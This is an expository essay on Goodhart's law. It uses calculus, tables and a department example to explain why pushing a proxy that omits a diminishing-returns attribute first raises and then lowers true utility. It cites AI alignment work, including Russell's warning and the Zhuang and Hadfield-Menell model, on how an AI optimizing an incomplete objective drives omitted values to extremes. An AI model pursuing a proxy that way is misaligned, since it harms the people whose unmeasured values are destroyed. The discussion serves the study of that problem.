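# Strict concavity and the point where gains on a proxy start lowering true utility

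## What do a proxy, an omitted attribute and diminishing marginal utility mean?

A proxy is a simplified stand-in for something people value but find hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare, and many people use step counts as a proxy for health. Raising a proxy often does some good, but pushing it hard is riskier. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One version of the problem has a precise mathematical form, in which the value people care about can rise at first and then fall as an optimizer keeps raising the proxy. A common explanation starts from diminishing marginal utility, an old idea in economics that the more of something people already have, the less they benefit from one more unit.

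In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that wants to do good research and measures its success by the number of papers its members publish. At first, the extra papers are a real gain. But the members have limited time, and the count ignores how significant and original each paper is. They can raise the count by spending less time on each paper, and eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper.

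True utility is the function that measures how good a state of the world is, taking into account everything that matters. For the department, it is research success in the full sense. The proxy is the function the department maximizes, which is its publication count. Both functions take attributes of the world as inputs. The number of papers is a named attribute because the proxy depends on it. The quality of each paper is an omitted attribute because it affects true utility but not the proxy. When there are only two attributes, x is the named one and y is the omitted one.

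Neth states this more generally. A list of n numbers, one for each attribute, describes the state of the world. True utility depends on all n of them, and the proxy depends on only k, where k < n. Neth calls this a subset proxy and distinguishes it from two other kinds. A proxy can include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, for instance by using x + y when the true weights are unequal. It can also track something that nobody values for its own sake but that tends to accompany what people do value. A publication count would be such a proxy if papers mattered only as a sign of good work. The argument about diminishing returns is simplest for subset proxies, whose only fault is omission.

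An attribute can be omitted without anyone being careless. Neth builds on the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which assumes that people care about too many things to list them all for a machine. True utility in such a model is an idealization that includes the correct trade-off between any two attributes, although no one could write it down.

With unlimited time the omission would do little harm, since the department could publish more without neglecting anything. The conflict comes from a fixed budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express the budget as a cost function that rises with every attribute and must not exceed a set limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A state is feasible if it satisfies both constraints. The frontier consists of the feasible states in which raising one attribute requires lowering another. A department whose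 members sit on two committees doing the same job is below its frontier, because abolishing one would free hours for more and better papers. Once no hours are wasted, the department is on the frontier, and writing another paper takes hours from something else.

### Marginal and total value

How much the department loses by taking an hour from quality depends on how much quality it has left. Economists arrived at this idea through a puzzle about prices. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that nothing is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal.

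The distinction between total value and marginal value explains why water is cheaper than diamonds. The total value of water is enormous, because the first quart or so a day keeps a person alive. The next few gallons are for cooking and washing, which matter less. After that people water the lawn, and at some point another gallon is a nuisance. Marginal utility is the gain in true utility from one small extra unit of an attribute, with the others held fixed. Where water is plentiful, its marginal utility is close to zero, and the price reflects the value of the marginal gallon. Diamonds are scarce, so one more diamond is still worth a lot to somebody. A drought would quickly raise the marginal utility of water without changing the water itself.

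Care in research also has diminishing marginal utility. In a department where every paper has been through months of checking, one hour less makes almost no difference. A manager who looked only at that hour might wrongly conclude that checking as a whole is worth very little.

Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a Prussian civil servant, built a theory on this kind of reasoning and published it in 1854, largely at his own expense. According to *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, a profile on the HET Website, an online history of economic thought, the book was ignored, and Gossen ordered all copies destroyed shortly before his death in 1858. A copy resurfaced twenty years later, after William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras had independently developed much the same theory.

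Economists usually reduce Gossen's theory to two laws. Under the first, a person's enjoyment of something shrinks steadily as they continue it without a break, until they have had enough. *A Tale of Two Destinies* (Tubaro, 2014) explains that Gossen stated this law in terms of time and only afterwards derived the familiar version, in which each extra unit of a good satisfies less than the one before.

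Gossen's second law is about dividing a budget. Take a person with several enjoyments to choose from and too little time to exhaust them all. The person gets the most out of the time by stopping each enjoyment at the same intensity, so that the last minute yields as much in one use as in any other. Where goods have different prices, the rule applies to the last unit of money:

marginal utility of good 1 ÷ price of good 1 = marginal utility of good 2 ÷ price of good 2

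If we replace prices with resource costs, each side of this equation is an attribute's sensitivity, which is the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the department has 20 hours a week to divide between producing papers and improving them, and each attribute is measured by the hours spent on it. Let true utility be 2√x + √y. The best division is 16 hours for x and 4 for y, which gives a true utility of 8 + 2 = 10. At that division, a little more time on either activity adds utility at the same rate, a quarter of a unit per hour. Moving one hour in either direction lowers true utility to about 9.98.

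Tubaro reports that Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who wrote the introduction to the English translation of Gossen's book, objected to the two laws' shared label because the first is a postulate and the second is a theorem. If the last hour yields more in one use than in another, moving a little time to the better use raises the total. Because returns diminish, each such move narrows the gap, and once the gap has closed, moving more time no longer raises the total. The one exception is a use whose first hour yields less than the last hour elsewhere, which should get no time.

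The first law has no such proof, and counterexamples are easy to think of. A mathematical proof with one gap may be worth almost nothing until someone fills the gap, so the last hour of checking can be worth more than all the earlier ones. Some wants, such as curiosity, also seem much harder to satisfy than hunger. Diminishing returns are a reasonable default for most things people value, but whether they hold for a particular omitted attribute is an empirical question.

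### Linear and strictly concave utility

In mathematical terms, the first law is a claim about the shape of a curve. The table compares two ways true utility might depend on the omitted attribute. An amount y contributes 2y in the first and √y in the second. The table starts with a plentiful supply and cuts it to a quarter at each step. The marginal values are the slopes of the two curves, 2 for the first and 1/(2√y) for the second.

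| Amount of y | Total value, 2y | Marginal value, 2y | Total value, √y | Marginal value, √y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 2 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The function 2y is linear, so each unit of y adds 2 to utility however much y there is. Under √y, the marginal value of y doubles every time the supply falls to a quarter of its previous level, and it grows without limit as y approaches zero. Taking a small amount from a supply of 0.25 lowers utility eight times as much as taking the same amount from a supply of 16.

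The square root is strictly concave, which means that its graph lies above every straight line joining two of its points. Written out for a function U and any two different amounts a and b, the condition is

U(ta + (1 − t)b) > tU(a) + (1 − t)U(b) for every t strictly between 0 and 1.

The left side is the utility of a mixture of the two amounts, and the right side is the same mixture of their utilities. With a = 0, b = 16 and t = ½, the square root gives √8, or about 2.83, on the left and 2 on the right. The linear function gives 16 on both sides. For one attribute, strict concavity means that marginal utility keeps falling as the amount grows. With several attributes, a function can be curved in one direction and straight in another. For example, x + √y has diminishing returns in y and constant returns in x.

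Both 2y and √y rank amounts of y in the same order, since more is better under either, but they differ in how much utility each increase in y adds. Calling true utility concave therefore assumes that the size of a gain is meaningful, not just the ranking of states. Decision theory normally allows this assumption because, as Neth notes, its utility functions are usually unique up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies the function by a positive number and adds a constant. Such a transformation keeps a straight line straight and a strictly concave curve strictly concave.

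### Optimization as movement along a path

It is natural to think of an optimizer as something that picks the best option and jumps to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model it as gradual change. The world starts in a state s(0), the optimizer alters it at some rate f, and the state at time t is the starting state plus all the changes so far:

s(t) = s(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(u) du

Every state along the way has to be feasible, and in the long run the proxy has to approach the highest value the budget allows. If the proxy reaches that value, the world is in the end state. The model assumes nothing else about how the optimizer works, so its results have to hold for any route the optimizer might take. Neth uses a sequence of separate steps instead of a continuous path and is equally permissive about the route. Neth points out that a model this general can't be used to predict speed, so an optimizer might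 take a week or a century to get close to the end state.

On one possible path, the department with 20 hours starts by spending 6 on producing papers (x) and 10 on improving them (y), and wastes the other 4. It first puts the wasted hours into producing papers, which brings it to the frontier at 10 and 10. From there it can only raise x by lowering y, so it moves to 14 and 6, and finally to 20 and 0. The publication count rises at every step. A model that includes the path lets us evaluate true utility at each of these points as well as at the last one.

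AI researchers raised a similar worry well before anyone proved theorems about it. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined an online discussion of the technologist Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which dismissed much of the fear of AI as a kind of religious myth. Russell replied that the main concern is machines becoming very good at making decisions, as judged by a human-written objective, rather than machines becoming conscious. If the objective depends on only some of the variables, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

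Neth quotes the remark as the intuition behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The remark is informal, and the word "often" is needed because an optimizer has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its objective. The remark also doesn't specify whether the extreme will be high or low. A fixed budget gives the optimizer a reason to change the variable and determines the direction. Every hour the department spends improving papers is an hour it could spend producing more of them, so if only the count matters, there is pressure to lower quality. How much the department loses by giving up one of those hours depends on how many it has already given up.

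## Why does pushing a proxy first raise true utility and then lower it?

The benefit of an extra hour of writing also shrinks, from a lot when the department hardly publishes to very little when it publishes every week. Each hour moved from quality to quantity therefore brings a smaller benefit and a larger loss than the hour before it. Even if the early moves are worthwhile, later ones may not be, though the publication count rises with every move.

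Suppose the department has 100 hours a week to divide between producing papers (x) and improving them (y), and true utility is √x + √y. At first, its members spend 10 hours producing papers and 90 improving them. They waste no time, so the department is on its frontier. A new head of department then tries to maximize the publication count, which rises in proportion to x.

### The slope along the frontier

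The general argument needs only a little calculus. Let u(x) be the value of the named attribute, v(y) the value of the omitted one, and B the budget. True utility is separable here, which means that it is a sum, u(x) + v(y), in which the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the amount of the other. On the frontier x + y = B, so y is whatever x leaves over, and true utility depends on x alone:

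V(x) = u(x) + v(B − x)

The slope of V is the change in true utility from moving one small unit of the budget from y to x:

V′(x) = u′(x) − v′(B − x)

Here u′(x) is the marginal utility of x, which the move gains, and v′(B − x) is the marginal utility of y, which the move loses. If u and v are both strictly concave, then as x grows, u′(x) falls and v′(B − x) rises because less y remains. The slope, u′(x) − v′(B − x), therefore falls as x grows, so it changes sign at most once, from positive to negative.

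V therefore can't have a second peak. If x is worth more than y at the margin in the starting state, and y is worth more than x by the time y has run out, true utility rises to a single peak and then falls. But the starting state may already be past the peak, and then true utility falls from the first hour moved. Neth allows for this and calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises true utility in some neighborhood of the starting state. In the two-attribute case, that means u′ is larger than v′ at the start. Alternatively, x may stay worth more than y at the margin right up to the end state, and then maximizing the proxy does no harm. The square root rules this out, because the marginal value of y grows without limit as y approaches zero.

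The table follows the department along its frontier.

| Hours producing papers (x) | Hours improving papers (y) | True utility | Marginal value of x | Marginal value of y | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.65 | 0.158 | 0.053 | +0.105 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 | 0.053 | 0.158 | −0.105 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.95 | 0.050 | 0.500 | −0.450 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.050 | no limit | no limit |

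At the start, moving an hour from improvement to production adds three times as much true utility as it removes. The perfectionists were spending their ninetieth hour of improvement on papers that hardly needed it, and the new target corrects this. When the hours are evenly split, moving more of them gains nothing. At 90 hours of production and 10 of improvement, moving an hour removes three times as much utility as it adds, and with one hour of improvement left the ratio is about ten to one.

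True utility declines both because the named attribute, x, has diminishing returns and because the omitted attribute, y, becomes scarce and therefore more valuable. A common explanation mentions only the scarcity. Between x = 10 and x = 90, the marginal value of x falls by exactly as much as the marginal value of y rises, so each accounts for half of the change in slope. Scarcity accounts for nearly all of the change between x = 90 and x = 99, where the marginal value of x hardly moves while the marginal value of y more than triples.

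### The turning point, the break-even point and the end state

The turning point is at x = 50, where true utility is 14.14. The break-even point is at x = 90, where true utility is back at its starting value of 12.65. In the end state, the department spends all 100 hours producing papers, and true utility is 10.

Over the first 40 hours moved, the extra papers add 3.91 and the lost quality takes away 2.42, for a net gain of 1.49. Over the next 40, the papers add 2.42 and the lost quality takes away 3.91, which cancels the gain. Over the last 10, the papers add only 0.51 and the lost quality takes away 3.16, for a net loss of 2.65, which is larger than the gain from the first 40 hours.

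Neth measures the harm in the end state in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the end state, which for the department is 14.14 − 10 = 4.14. Actual proxy loss uses the starting state instead of the best feasible one, which gives 12.65 − 10 = 2.65. Someone deciding whether to pay for a better measure of research would want the ideal loss, since maximizing true utility is worth the extra cost only if that cost is smaller than the ideal loss. The actual loss matters to someone whose only alternative is to leave the department alone.

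The turning point on the frontier depends only on the budget and on how people value the two attributes, while the break-even point also depends on where the department started. If the members had begun with 30 hours of production and 70 of improvement, true utility would have started at 13.84 and returned to that level at x = 70 instead of 90. So a department that is already well run has less to gain from raising the count, and a smaller increase is enough to leave it worse off. The start and the break-even point are equally far from 50 because x and y have the same value function here, so this symmetry doesn't hold in general.

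### Small and large overshoots

At the turning point the slope is zero, so the first small step past it costs almost nothing. To find out how quickly the cost builds up, we can approximate V near its peak by a parabola. The loss from going d units too far is then about half the curvature of V at the peak, multiplied by d². For the department this comes to

loss ≈ 0.0007 × d²

Doubling the overshoot roughly quadruples the loss, as long as the overshoot is small.

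| Hours past the turning point | Actual loss | Loss by the parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 4.14 | 1.77 |

Going ten hours past the peak loses less than a twentieth of what the department gained in reaching it. Missing the peak by a little loses almost nothing, so the exact location of the turning point isn't very important. Further out, the parabola underestimates the loss because the curvature of V increases as y runs low. By the end state, it gives less than half of the actual loss.

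Any smooth curve is nearly level around an interior peak, so the flat top does not depend on diminishing returns. The approximation does require a smooth curve, and the curve may not be smooth for a department that begins with wasted hours.

### Two sources of the early rise

In the example so far, true utility rises because x is worth more than y at the margin. It can also rise if the department has unspent resources, because x can then grow without taking anything from y.

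Suppose the department starts with 10 hours of production, 40 of improvement and 50 wasted hours. The head of department puts the wasted hours into production, which takes x from 10 to 60 while y stays at 40. True utility rises from 9.49 to 14.07, entirely because the slack is put to use. The department is now on its frontier, but already past the best division. Any further hour of production has to come from y, so the very next one lowers true utility.

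This kind of peak has a corner. Another hour of production adds about 0.065 to true utility just before the wasted hours run out, but subtracts about 0.015 just afterwards, because the hour no longer comes from wasted time. Going 10 hours past this peak lowers true utility by 0.23, about three times as much as going 10 hours past the smooth one. The starting state was so poor that even the end state, with a true utility of 10, is slightly better, so this department has no break-even point.

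The two sources can also work one after the other. With 60 hours of improvement and 30 wasted hours, slack raises true utility from 10.91 to 14.07, and a favorable trade-off then raises it to 14.14. The totals alone don't show that nearly all of this gain came from using up waste. While slack lasts, rising true utility is no evidence that the trade-off at the frontier will be favorable. A rise from slack also doesn't depend on diminishing returns, so it would occur even if true utility were linear.

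The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* argues that optimizing a proxy does harm because of trade-offs, not merely because the proxy is imperfect. If the proxy is the true objective plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, maximizing it harder still improves the true objective on average under a wide variety of assumptions. The essay illustrates the trade-offs with the old story of Soviet nail factories that had to meet a target for the number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. In a simplified model of such a factory, the number of machines affects only the number of nails, so the target is a good guide to ordering machines. The shape of the mold affects both the number and size of the nails, so a smaller mold helps meet the target but makes the nails less useful.

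Even then, the harm may not be immediate. A mold picked at random is as likely to be too big as too small. A factory making giant, useless nails can switch to a smaller mold and make more and better nails. The factory was below its frontier, and pursuing the target moved it to the frontier.

According to the essay, most real organizations have little slack of this kind left. When a change improves one performance indicator and harms none, everybody agrees to it quickly. Changes that involve a trade-off lead to arguments, for example between the sales department and quality assurance, and the settlement they reach probably isn't optimal. A typical organization would then be somewhere on its frontier but away from the best point. If its compromise leans towards too few nails, perhaps because of a perfectionist culture, a push for more nails helps until the factory passes the best point. This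 is plausible but not demonstrated, and organizations do put up with obvious waste, like the department with two committees doing the same job. The essay also gives no reason to expect the compromise to lean towards too few nails, and if it leans towards too many, the push does harm from the start.

A commenter on the essay gives an even smaller example, in which the objective is x + y and x and y are restricted to the circle x² + y² = 2. The example starts from the best point, x = y = 1. Maximizing x then leads to x = √2 and y = 0, and the objective drops from 2 to about 1.41 without rising first. Someone objects in a reply that nobody in that position would have had a reason to choose x as a proxy. If the states inside the circle are also available, raising x improves the objective at every interior point, which would explain why x looked like a good proxy.

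A proxy usually has some kind of track record before anyone adopts it, but optimization doesn't have to start in the interior for that record to be good. The perfectionist department has no slack, and raising x still increases true utility for 40 hours. Starting with either slack or a favorable trade-off can give a proxy a good record, but the record stops holding once the slack or the favorable trade-off is used up.

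### More than two attributes

With two attributes and no waste, the only way to raise x is to lower y by the same amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume much less in their basic model, where an optimizer could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny increase in a named one and still raise the proxy. This can lower true utility from the start, so they add a condition called efficiency. An efficient optimizer may reduce omitted attributes only to raise the proxy, and it must put all the resources this frees into the named attributes.

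Under this condition, they prove a many-attribute version of the early rise. Suppose true utility is concave, the cost function is convex, and both are smooth. Suppose also that the proxy includes the attributes that yield the most true utility per unit of resource in the starting state (those with the highest sensitivities), and values them as true utility does when every omitted attribute is held at its starting level. Then, in some neighborhood of the starting state, any efficient increase in the proxy also increases true utility. As with the perfectionists, whose hours all had the same cost, resources move from attributes where they yield little to attributes where they yield more.

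The guarantee is local because sensitivities change as the state changes. In the proof, the gain from reallocating resources grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the correction for curvature grows with the square of the distance. The gain is therefore larger close to the start, but the correction may exceed it further away. At an interior optimum, all sensitivities are equal and the budget is fully spent, which is Gossen's rule for many goods, so no choice of named attributes has an advantage.

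True utility past the optimum is harder to describe, because a system with many attributes can reach the same proxy score in many ways, some much worse than others. But we can still put an upper bound on it. For each proxy score p, let W(p) be the highest true utility of any feasible state that scores at least p. No optimizer that has reached a score of p can be in a state with true utility above W(p), whatever route it took and even if it tries to keep true utility high.

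A standard result in convex optimization shows that this best-case curve, W, is concave if true utility and the proxy are both concave and the feasible set is convex. Concave means the same as strictly concave, except that the graph may contain straight stretches. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Freund's *Duality Theory of Constrained Optimization* (2004) proves the corresponding result for minimization problems, and reversing the signs gives the version for W.

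The department example shows how the proof works. The best true utility is 14.07 at a publication score of at least 60, and 13.42 at a score of at least 80. The state halfway between the two best states is feasible because the feasible set is convex. It scores at least 70 because the proxy is concave, and its true utility is at least 13.74, the average of the two values, because true utility is concave. The best state with a score of at least 70 must therefore have a true utility of at least 13.74, and its actual value is 13.84. The same steps work for any two scores and any mixture of them, so the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

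Raising the required score can also only remove states from consideration, so W can't increase. A concave curve that never increases is flat up to some score and then falls, and its fall never slows down. If true utility is strictly concave, the fall keeps getting steeper. The flat part ends at the highest proxy score that a state with maximum true utility can have.

For the department, W is flat at 14.14 until x = 50 and then coincides with V. True utility starts at 12.65 and rises at first as the department moves towards the ceiling set by W. The lower the starting utility, the more it can rise. Beyond x = 50 the ceiling falls, so true utility falls even for the most careful optimizer.

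### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The proxy includes only ad revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is about as hard to measure as diversity. Well-being is the hardest to measure. At the start, the system shows posts in chronological or random order, and diversity and well-being are high. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly while the proxy keeps rising. They repeated the simulation with every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and true utility ended up below its starting value each time.

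The users' limited attention is represented by a budget, which requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. So 5 units of diversity take 25 units of attention, and 10 units take all 100. Each attribute grows with the square root of the attention given to it, so it has the same square-root returns as the department's papers.

We can work out the best-case curve for this example if the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality and no attribute can fall below zero. The best state has 5 units of everything, which gives a proxy score of 10 and a true utility of 20. To reach a higher score p as cheaply as possible, the system should divide it equally between the two named attributes, and the remaining attention should go equally to diversity and well-being. This gives

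W(p) = p + √(200 − p²) for p from 10 to about 14.14

| Required proxy score | Best true utility available | True utility lost per extra proxy point |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 20.00 | 0 |
| 11 | 19.89 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 19.48 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 18.57 | 1.33 |
| 14 | 16.00 | 6.00 |
| 14.14 | 14.14 | no limit |

The first proxy point beyond 10 lowers true utility by 0.11, and the fourth lowers it by 2.57. These figures assume that the system makes every trade-off as well as possible. A system that reached a score of 10 through ad revenue alone would use up all the attention and leave nothing for the other attributes, so its true utility would be 10, half the maximum possible at that score.

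### The price of one more proxy point

The last column of the table is the downward slope of the best-case curve, also called a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose a planner cares about true utility but also receives a bonus for every proxy point. With no bonus, the planner ignores the proxy and picks the state with the highest true utility. As the bonus rises, the planner accepts more damage to the omitted attributes in return for a higher score. The multiplier at a score p is the bonus that would make the planner choose that score. For the department, a bonus of 0.105 per hour of production would make 90 hours the best choice, which matches the slope at x = 90.

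An inequality derived in *Convex Optimization* shows that this price also bounds the effect of larger changes. On the best-case curve, raising the required score lowers true utility by at least the current price times the increase, and lowering the required score raises true utility by at most the current price times the decrease. At x = 90, the price is 0.105, so requiring 10 more hours loses at least 1.05, and the actual loss is 2.65. Requiring 10 fewer hours recovers at most 1.05, and the actual gain is 0.77. Anyone who uses the current price to estimate the loss from pushing further will therefore tend to underestimate it.

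If the problem meets the assumptions above, the true utility lost per extra unit of proxy score is finite at any score that some feasible state strictly exceeds. Freund calls a problem stable when its best value doesn't change infinitely steeply as the constraint moves, and shows that this kind of room to spare is enough for stability. The end state has no room to spare, because no feasible state has a higher score. For both the department and the recommendation system, the loss per extra unit grows without limit as the score approaches its maximum. In the department, this is because the last hours of improvement are worth more and more. In the recommendation system, a unit of diversity or well-being is always worth the same, but when little of either is left, cutting it further frees hardly any attention, so each extra unit of proxy score uses up more and more of them.

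## What changes if true utility is linear?

If an hour of work is always worth the same, however many hours the department already spends on it, the peak disappears. Let true utility be ax + by, where a and b are fixed weights, and let the frontier be x + y = B as before. This frontier is a straight line, because an hour taken from improving papers always becomes exactly one hour of producing them. True utility along it is

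V(x) = ax + b(B − x)

and its slope is a − b everywhere. If a is larger than b, every hour moved adds the same amount, right up to the last. If b is larger, every hour moved subtracts the same amount, starting with the first. A constant slope can't change sign, so maximizing the proxy either helps all the way or hurts from the first step. With equal weights it makes no difference.

The table shows two departments that differ only in the weights. Each has 100 hours and starts with 10 on production and 90 on improvement.

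| Hours producing papers (x) | Hours improving papers (y) | True utility 3x + y | True utility x + 3y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 120 | 280 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 90 | 10 | 280 | 120 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

In the first department, true utility rises from 120 to 300, and the end state is the best feasible one. The department gives up 90 hours of improvement worth 1 each, but those hours yield 270 in production. In the second department, the 90 hours are worth 270 in improvement and only 90 in production, so true utility falls from 280 to 100.

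With linear utility, draining an omitted attribute completely loses b × y₀, its weight times its starting amount. The net change on this frontier is (a − b) × y₀. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate both figures in advance. Even without the weights, the department could move a single hour and see whether true utility rises, which would show whether moving all 90 would raise it too. This works only if the department wastes no hours and the frontier is straight, because on a curved frontier the effect of moving each hour can change even when utility is linear.

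Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The proof depends only on the proxy and the budget, so the result holds for both departments. They remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and with 3x + y it is the best one available. They also give conditions under which any incomplete proxy eventually does harm, provided that omitted attributes can fall far enough. One condition is that each attribute's sensitivity tends to zero as its amount grows. This condition fails in the linear departments because the sensitivities stay at 3 and 1 however the hours are divided, so whether a proxy does harm depends on which attribute it measures.

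Linear utility is just as all-or-nothing when a proxy includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a true utility of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b, where a and b are now the attributes themselves, and notes that the outcome depends on the shape of the feasible region. If the frontier is a + b = 100, the optimizer puts everything into b and true utility is 100, half of what was possible. Only the order of the weights matters on this frontier. A proxy of 1.01a + b would lead to the best state, although it underweights a almost as badly as equal weights would. A proxy of 0.99a + b reverses the order and loses half the value, but its ratio of weights is also off by more than a factor of two. A tiny error can reverse the order only if the true weights are almost equal, and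 then the loss is tiny too.

Cross and colleagues also prove how far such proxies can lower true utility when the feasible region is bounded. There is a proxy that increases in every attribute and brings true utility down to a given level under any optimizer if and only if the frontier contains a point at or below that level. When utility is linear and the frontier is straight, the lowest true utility on the frontier is always at one of its ends, and here it is 100.

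### Treating concave value as linear

People seldom know how their utility changes over the whole range of possible amounts. They are more likely to know what a little more or a little less would be worth to them now, and they may estimate the value of a larger change by multiplying that figure by the size of the change. In the department with true utility √x + √y, an hour of production is worth 0.158 at the start and an hour of improvement is worth 0.053. Multiplying the difference by the number of hours moved gives the predictions in the second column.

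| Hours moved | Predicted change in true utility | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10 | +1.05 | +0.77 |
| 40 | +4.22 | +1.49 |
| 80 | +8.43 | 0 |
| 90 | +9.49 | −2.65 |

The prediction is good for one hour and tolerable for ten. For all 90 hours, which reduce y to zero, the predicted net gain is 9.5, but the department loses 2.65. The predicted true utility in the end state is about 22, although no feasible state exceeds 14.14.

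Both halves of the calculation make the change look better than it is. Based on the starting values, the extra papers should add 14.23, but they add 6.84. The lost quality should subtract 4.74, but it subtracts 9.49. The loss is underestimated because the rule multiplies the stock by a weight that is really a marginal value. For a square root, marginal value times stock is always half of the total value, so the rule misses half of the loss, and with other functions it can miss much more. If the value of quality were the natural logarithm of y, the rule would put the loss at exactly 1 whatever the stock, while the actual loss would grow without limit as y approached zero.

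The square root and the logarithm are both strictly concave, and under both the marginal value of y grows without limit as y approaches zero. But under the square root, giving up all 90 hours lowers utility by only √90, or about 9.49, because the very high marginal values apply to very small amounts of y. So strict concavity alone doesn't make the total loss unlimited. It isn't necessary for an unlimited loss either, since linear utility also falls without limit if the omitted attribute has no minimum.

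### How replaceable the omitted attribute is

Under linear utility, enough extra papers can always make up for lost quality, and the exchange rate never gets worse. At the opposite extreme, no number of papers can make up for lost quality. Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution. *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (Bergstrom, 2015) defines it as the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. A firm that can easily replace one input with the other has a high elasticity.

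The same measure also applies to attributes that people value. Suppose the amount of y halves relative to x. With an elasticity of 10, the marginal value of y relative to x rises by 7%. With an elasticity of 2 it rises by 41%, with an elasticity of 1 it doubles, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it quadruples.

A utility function whose elasticity is the same everywhere has the form

U(x, y) = (αxᵖ + (1 − α)yᵖ)^(1/p)

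where α is the weight on x and the elasticity σ is 1/(1 − p). The Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions* gives the two extremes. At p = 1 the function is linear, and as p goes to minus infinity it depends only on whichever input is scarcer. In between, as p approaches zero, Bergstrom shows that the function becomes a product, xᵅy¹⁻ᵅ, with an elasticity of 1.

The demand functions in Rutherford (2002), *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions*, give the best division of a budget under this kind of utility. If both attributes cost the same and x has a weight of 0.75, the best share for x is

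3^σ / (1 + 3^σ)

On the frontier, this share is the turning point for a proxy that counts only x. The table shows the turning point for a department with 100 hours that starts, as before, with 10 hours for production and 90 for improvement.

| Elasticity of substitution | Turning point (hours of x) | True utility at the start | At the turning point | In the end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (linear) | 100 (the end state) | 30.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
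| 10 | 99.998 | 28.4 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| 2 | 90 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| 1 | 75 | 17.3 | 57.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 12.9 | 53.6 | 0 |
| Near 0 | Near 50 | Near 10 | Near 50 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 10, a turning point exists, but the department would have to measure its time in seconds to find it. With an elasticity of 2, the turning point comes at 90 hours, and true utility at 100 hours is only 10% below its peak. That end state is still two and a half times as good as the start, so a manager who compared only those two would call the target a success. With an elasticity of 1 or less, true utility at the end state is zero.

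Rutherford points out that this form of utility doubles when the budget doubles, so losing a given percentage of utility is equivalent to losing the same percentage of income. At an elasticity of 2, maximizing the paper count is as bad as losing 10 of the 100 hours and dividing the other 90 in the best way. The loss depends on the weights as well as the elasticity. The earlier department with √x + √y also has an elasticity of 2, but its weights are equal, and maximizing the count there is as bad as losing half of the hours.

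Most of the deterioration happens between elasticities of 2 and 1. The end state is 10% below the peak at an elasticity of 2, 30% below at 1.5 and 93% below at 1.1. Returns diminish in all three cases, so someone who knows only that the omitted attribute has diminishing returns can't tell whether maximizing the proxy loses a tenth of the peak utility or nearly all of it.

It is hard to say where real attributes fall on this scale. Groth (2015), in *Natural resources and economic growth*, uses the same function for consumption of produced goods and the quality of the ecosystem. According to Groth, many environmental economists see good reasons for an elasticity below 1, because produced goods are poor replacements for clean air, water and basic foodstuffs. More consumption can then compensate for a worse environment only up to a limit. In the department with an elasticity of 0.5, for example,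 if only one hour goes into improvement, true utility stays below 4 however many hours go into production.

Groth uses the same elasticity, 1, to separate essential from inessential inputs to production. An economy can produce something without a resource only if the elasticity is above 1. The evidence on whether it is above 1 for energy, when capital is the replacement, is inconclusive. Groth also warns that the elasticity may change once an economy has moved far from today's proportions, so an estimate made near the starting state may be a poor guide to the end state. Relying on it would repeat, less obviously, the mistake of the manager who extended today's marginal values to all 90 hours.

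### Armstrong's argument that extreme optimization can be right

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. Each turn, it can stay where it is or move one square. One function gives it a point for every turn it spends in the left square, and the other gives it a point for every turn in the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second, and it has no way of learning more.

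The robot's best plan is to go left and stay there forever. A turn in the left square is worth 0.501 points in expectation and a turn in the right square 0.499, while crossing the center earns nothing. Armstrong argues that this plan is optimal even by the standard of the less likely reward, though it seems wrong that such a small difference in probability should make that reward irrelevant.

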